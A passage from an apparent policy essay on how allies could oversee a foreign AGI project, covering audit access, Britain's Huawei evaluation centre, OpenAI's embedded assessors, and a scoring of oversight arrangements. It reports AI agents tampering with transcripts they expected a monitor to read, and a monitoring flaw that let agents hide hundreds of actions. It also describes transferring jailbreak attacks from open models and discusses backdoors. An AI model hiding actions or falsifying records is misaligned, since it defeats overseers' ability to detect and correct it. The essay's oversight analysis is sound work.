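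Exercises can measure some of this. The host's security team could plant ten problems in a copy of the system and see how many the reviewers find and explain. This would be less informative about the third test, because a host that meant to deceive its allies would not reveal its best method in an exercise.

### Why testing from outside can miss the problem

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main technical reasons to doubt tests that rely only on a model's answers. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which questions matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. They also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying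 fault. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations often don't match how it reached its answer. A finite number of such tests can therefore prove that a fault exists but not that the model is free of faults.

Testers with access to a model's internals can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use that to search for prompts that produce harmful output instead of guessing. Researchers worked out several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, then tried them on the closed ones. Testers can also train the model a little further to see whether safety training has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it.

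Access to a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor worried that a model flatters users according to their politics could go beyond comparing answers and check whether the model's internal activations differ when a user claims to be conservative or liberal. If the two cases can't be distinguished from the activations, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

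Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, meaning code, training data, documents, deployment details and the developer's own test results. Later events support this point most strongly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring, using internal code, documents and conversations with technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. An institute that could only send questions to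 the model would probably have missed it, because the flaw was in the software around the model.

Other work weakens the case against black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats them as the minimum for any useful audit and notes that they show how a system behaves in practice, regardless of its internal workings. AISI's Zero Energy tests, in which OpenAI's models broke into a well-defended simulated network, measured a dangerous ability through questions and answers alone. Access to a model's internals does not guarantee reliable results either. Goyal and colleagues found that lie detectors with full access still did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

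The argument also does not require allies to hold the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the model. By their comparison, this allows every technique that uses a model's internals. They warned in 2024 that designing such a system was an unsolved problem, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some results, such as certain products of weights and internal values. Someone would therefore have to rule on disputed requests.

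Allies could first ask for the code of the monitoring and permission systems, where the July flaw was. A host with algorithmic secrets would find this code easier to share than its training data and methods, because it reveals less about how to train a model.

### When an ally's name becomes an endorsement

The political objection is that weak oversight may be worse than none. Part of what the host gets in return for access is legitimacy, and it gets this even if the reviewers see nothing important. A president under criticism can say that British and Japanese experts have examined the model. The allied minister who sent them then has a reason to defend the project and can no longer claim ignorance, as a government that stayed out could. Secrecy rules may also stop the reviewers from explaining how little they saw.

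A clean report from reviewers with poor access is weak evidence that the project has no serious problem. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that it has a hidden one. The reviewers report nothing wrong 95 per cent of the time when there is no problem, and 80 per cent of the time when there is one. Their clean report lowers the chance of a problem only to about 17 per cent. If better access cut the 80 per cent to 10, a clean report would lower the chance to under 3 per cent, though the public would hear the same announcement.

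As a partial remedy, Casper and colleagues propose that auditors always disclose what access and methods they had. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right with OpenAI, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. An allied government could insist on the same right for its reviewers, and refuse to let the host cite them without also publishing a list of what they could not check.

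### What limited access can still achieve

Allies can check some of the claims they care about, such as who approved a model and when, from records alone.

The risk of being caught can also deter breaches. If reviewers have a 30 per cent chance of catching any one breach, a project that breaks the rule ten times has a 97 per cent chance of being caught at least once. Staff who expect outsiders to read the approvals log have a reason to get approval. Deterrence works less well against a single decisive act, such as using a new model to seize power, after which the host may not care who finds out. It may also fail with AI agents. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents expected a program to read their transcripts, so they tampered with them.

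A right to delay deployment can matter more than a right to read internal documents. An ally that can read every document but has no part in decisions may only be able to watch a mistake happen, while one that receives only a dated notice but can hold up deployment for 14 days gains time to test the model and raise objections. The second ally also has leverage that the first lacks, because the host has a reason to answer its questions quickly to avoid losing days. But an ally that delayed deployment without examining any evidence would not know whether the delay was justified, and the host would soon treat its objections as obstruction.

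### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain has already tried oversight with much deeper access than seeing only a model's answers. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 to check the Chinese company's equipment for British telephone and broadband networks. Huawei owned it, but the centre's staff of about 40 needed the same clearance as British intelligence officers and could read Huawei's source code. From 2014 a board reported on the centre each year. The head of the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

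The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident as the centre learned more. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board accepted that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later it could offer "only limited assurance", and it repeated that judgement for 2018 and 2019.

The centre's 2018 work shows why access to source code was not enough. The centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators. Many were basic, such as default passwords and weak encryption, and some serious ones survived into newer versions. But the centre could not be sure it had read the right code. Source code must be built into the program that a machine runs, and Huawei's build process was so disorderly that nobody could show which code had produced the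 programs in British networks. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, some build machines still contained leftovers from earlier builds. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them.

In 2019 the centre matched the code to the running program for eight product builds, but it could still give only limited assurance. A match proves that reviewers have read the right code, but that code may still be flawed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* describes how Huawei introduced a major flaw while repairing a group of critical ones. Four operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each version. Work to replace an outdated operating system in the networks began 18 months after the NCSC found it in Huawei's products.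 Even limited assurance was possible only because the centre understood the defects well enough for the NCSC to direct repairs in an emergency.

AI reviewers would find one part of this easier, because a hash can show whether two machines hold the same model. But the monitoring software, tools and permission systems around a model are ordinary programs built from source code. Reviewers who read that code would face the centre's problem of not knowing whether it matches the program in use, unless the project could rebuild each program in front of them and get the same result.

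The centre's record also partly answers the worry about rubber stamps. A board with a Huawei executive as deputy chair agreed unanimously on reports that damaged the company, and published them. Its chair came from the reviewing government, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The reassuring 2016 verdict is harder to trust. Huawei's products may have become worse afterwards, or the centre may have learned where to look. When the centre found more vulnerabilities in 2019, the NCSC partly credited the centre's growing skill, which suggests that some of the early reassurance came from inexperience.

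Britain could act because it was the customer. When a serious flaw threatened the whole country in 2019, the centre delayed giving Huawei the full details so that British operators could protect their networks first. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products, because new American trade rules made it doubt it could still provide enough assurance about them. Allies of an AGI project could likewise withdraw their cooperation or endorsement when they can no longer check the project. They would have less leverage than Britain had over Huawei, since they would not be choosing among several suppliers.

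The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records that during 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board insisted that nothing should limit that freedom.

### Private assessors inside OpenAI

By late 2026, some private assessors could see more of an American developer's work than allied governments were known to see. On 16 November, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They can receive source code, training data and model checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training.

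| Assessor | Task | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
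| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Most of these limits come from thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length. Transluce confirms its six weeks on site in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Thezvi's post welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which draws on NPR reporting, adds that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it and is not on an approved list, which would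 deter most whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Allies could rely on these assessors to notice and understand a model that resists control, because they have the specialist skills and may see the model during training, long before an allied institute receives a finished version. They do worse on the third test because OpenAI selects many of the models and records they receive. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it may say when OpenAI has declined.

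Outside assessors would help allies least with acting in time. The reported terms give no assessor the power to delay a deployment. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time for the company to fix problems before publication. That is reasonable for software flaws but slow for an ally that learns only from published reports. METR and Redwood finished their July pilot on 11 August and described it publicly ten weeks later, on 22 October. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove passages from that summary, and the assessors were not free to say so. The assessors had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

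Assessors may also not be fully independent. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Assessors also hope to be invited back. A British assessor working inside an American project could lose access through an export order as quickly as AISI could.

An ally could reduce these problems by helping to commission the assessments as well as reading them. It could choose some of the questions, pay part of the cost and receive the full report on the same day as the host. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a partial model. Companies shared their most capable internal models with METR, which wrote each company a private report before publishing a general one. Under a similar arrangement, cleared allied officials could read the private reports. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's accreditation service could certify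 assurance firms, which would let an ally set its own standard for the assessors it trusts. AISI could then repeat a sample of the firms' tests.

### Scoring four arrangements

The scores below are judgements of how well each arrangement handles the problem it was designed to find. "Strong" means reviewers would probably pass the test, "partial" means they would pass it only for some problems, and "weak" means they would probably fail. Because the third test covers deception, the other three assume the evidence is genuine.

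| Arrangement | Notice | Understand | Spot a false picture | Act in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of American models | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Overseers of the bank-data programme | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong |

The table has no total because a strong score on one test cannot make up for a weak one on another. None of the four arrangements scores strongly on detecting a false picture, since the host controls much of what reviewers see in each.

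AISI's tests reveal dangerous abilities in the models it receives, but they can miss rare behaviour, and AISI never sees the models that developers withhold. It understands what it finds because the people who design the tests also read the full transcripts. It is weak on the third test because a developer could put a different version behind the same model name. It is also weak on the fourth, because it cannot delay a release and an informal White House request was reportedly enough to interrupt its access. A hash check and a 14-day waiting period could raise both weak scores to partial without showing AISI any more of a model's secrets.

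**The bank-data overseers** checked every search and the stated reason for it, which supports the first two scores, and could block a search before anyone received the results. Their score for false pictures is only partial because they depended on analysts writing the truth and could not see whether another agency was getting the same data elsewhere. These scores do not cover the European review team, which sampled 20 searches and would score weakly for noticing. The overseers' scores also reflect an unusually narrow task, since judging one search is far easier than judging an AI model.

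**A chemical weapons inspection.** Traces of a chemical weapon can survive cleaning, but inspectors have little time and may enter only some rooms. If they find a banned chemical, they know what it is and why it matters. They bring their own instruments and can record any refusal, though the inspected state has several days to prepare the site. The inspection is weak on acting in time because governments must agree on a response after the inspectors report. No state has ever used the procedure, so the first three scores rest on trials and exercises.

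**Intelsat for AGI.** The proposal would put half the data centres in founding countries other than the United States, so those governments might notice unexpected work on machines in their own countries and could check some of what Washington told them. They would know much less about the American half. The proposal scores weakly on understanding because votes and kill switches would not help founders interpret a test result, and a founder without its own testing institute would depend on the developer's account. It scores strongly on acting in time because four founders could block a major decision and each could reach a kill switch. That score assumes that the United States accepts the switches and that the final treaty requires the founders' consent, which Forethought's draft text does not.
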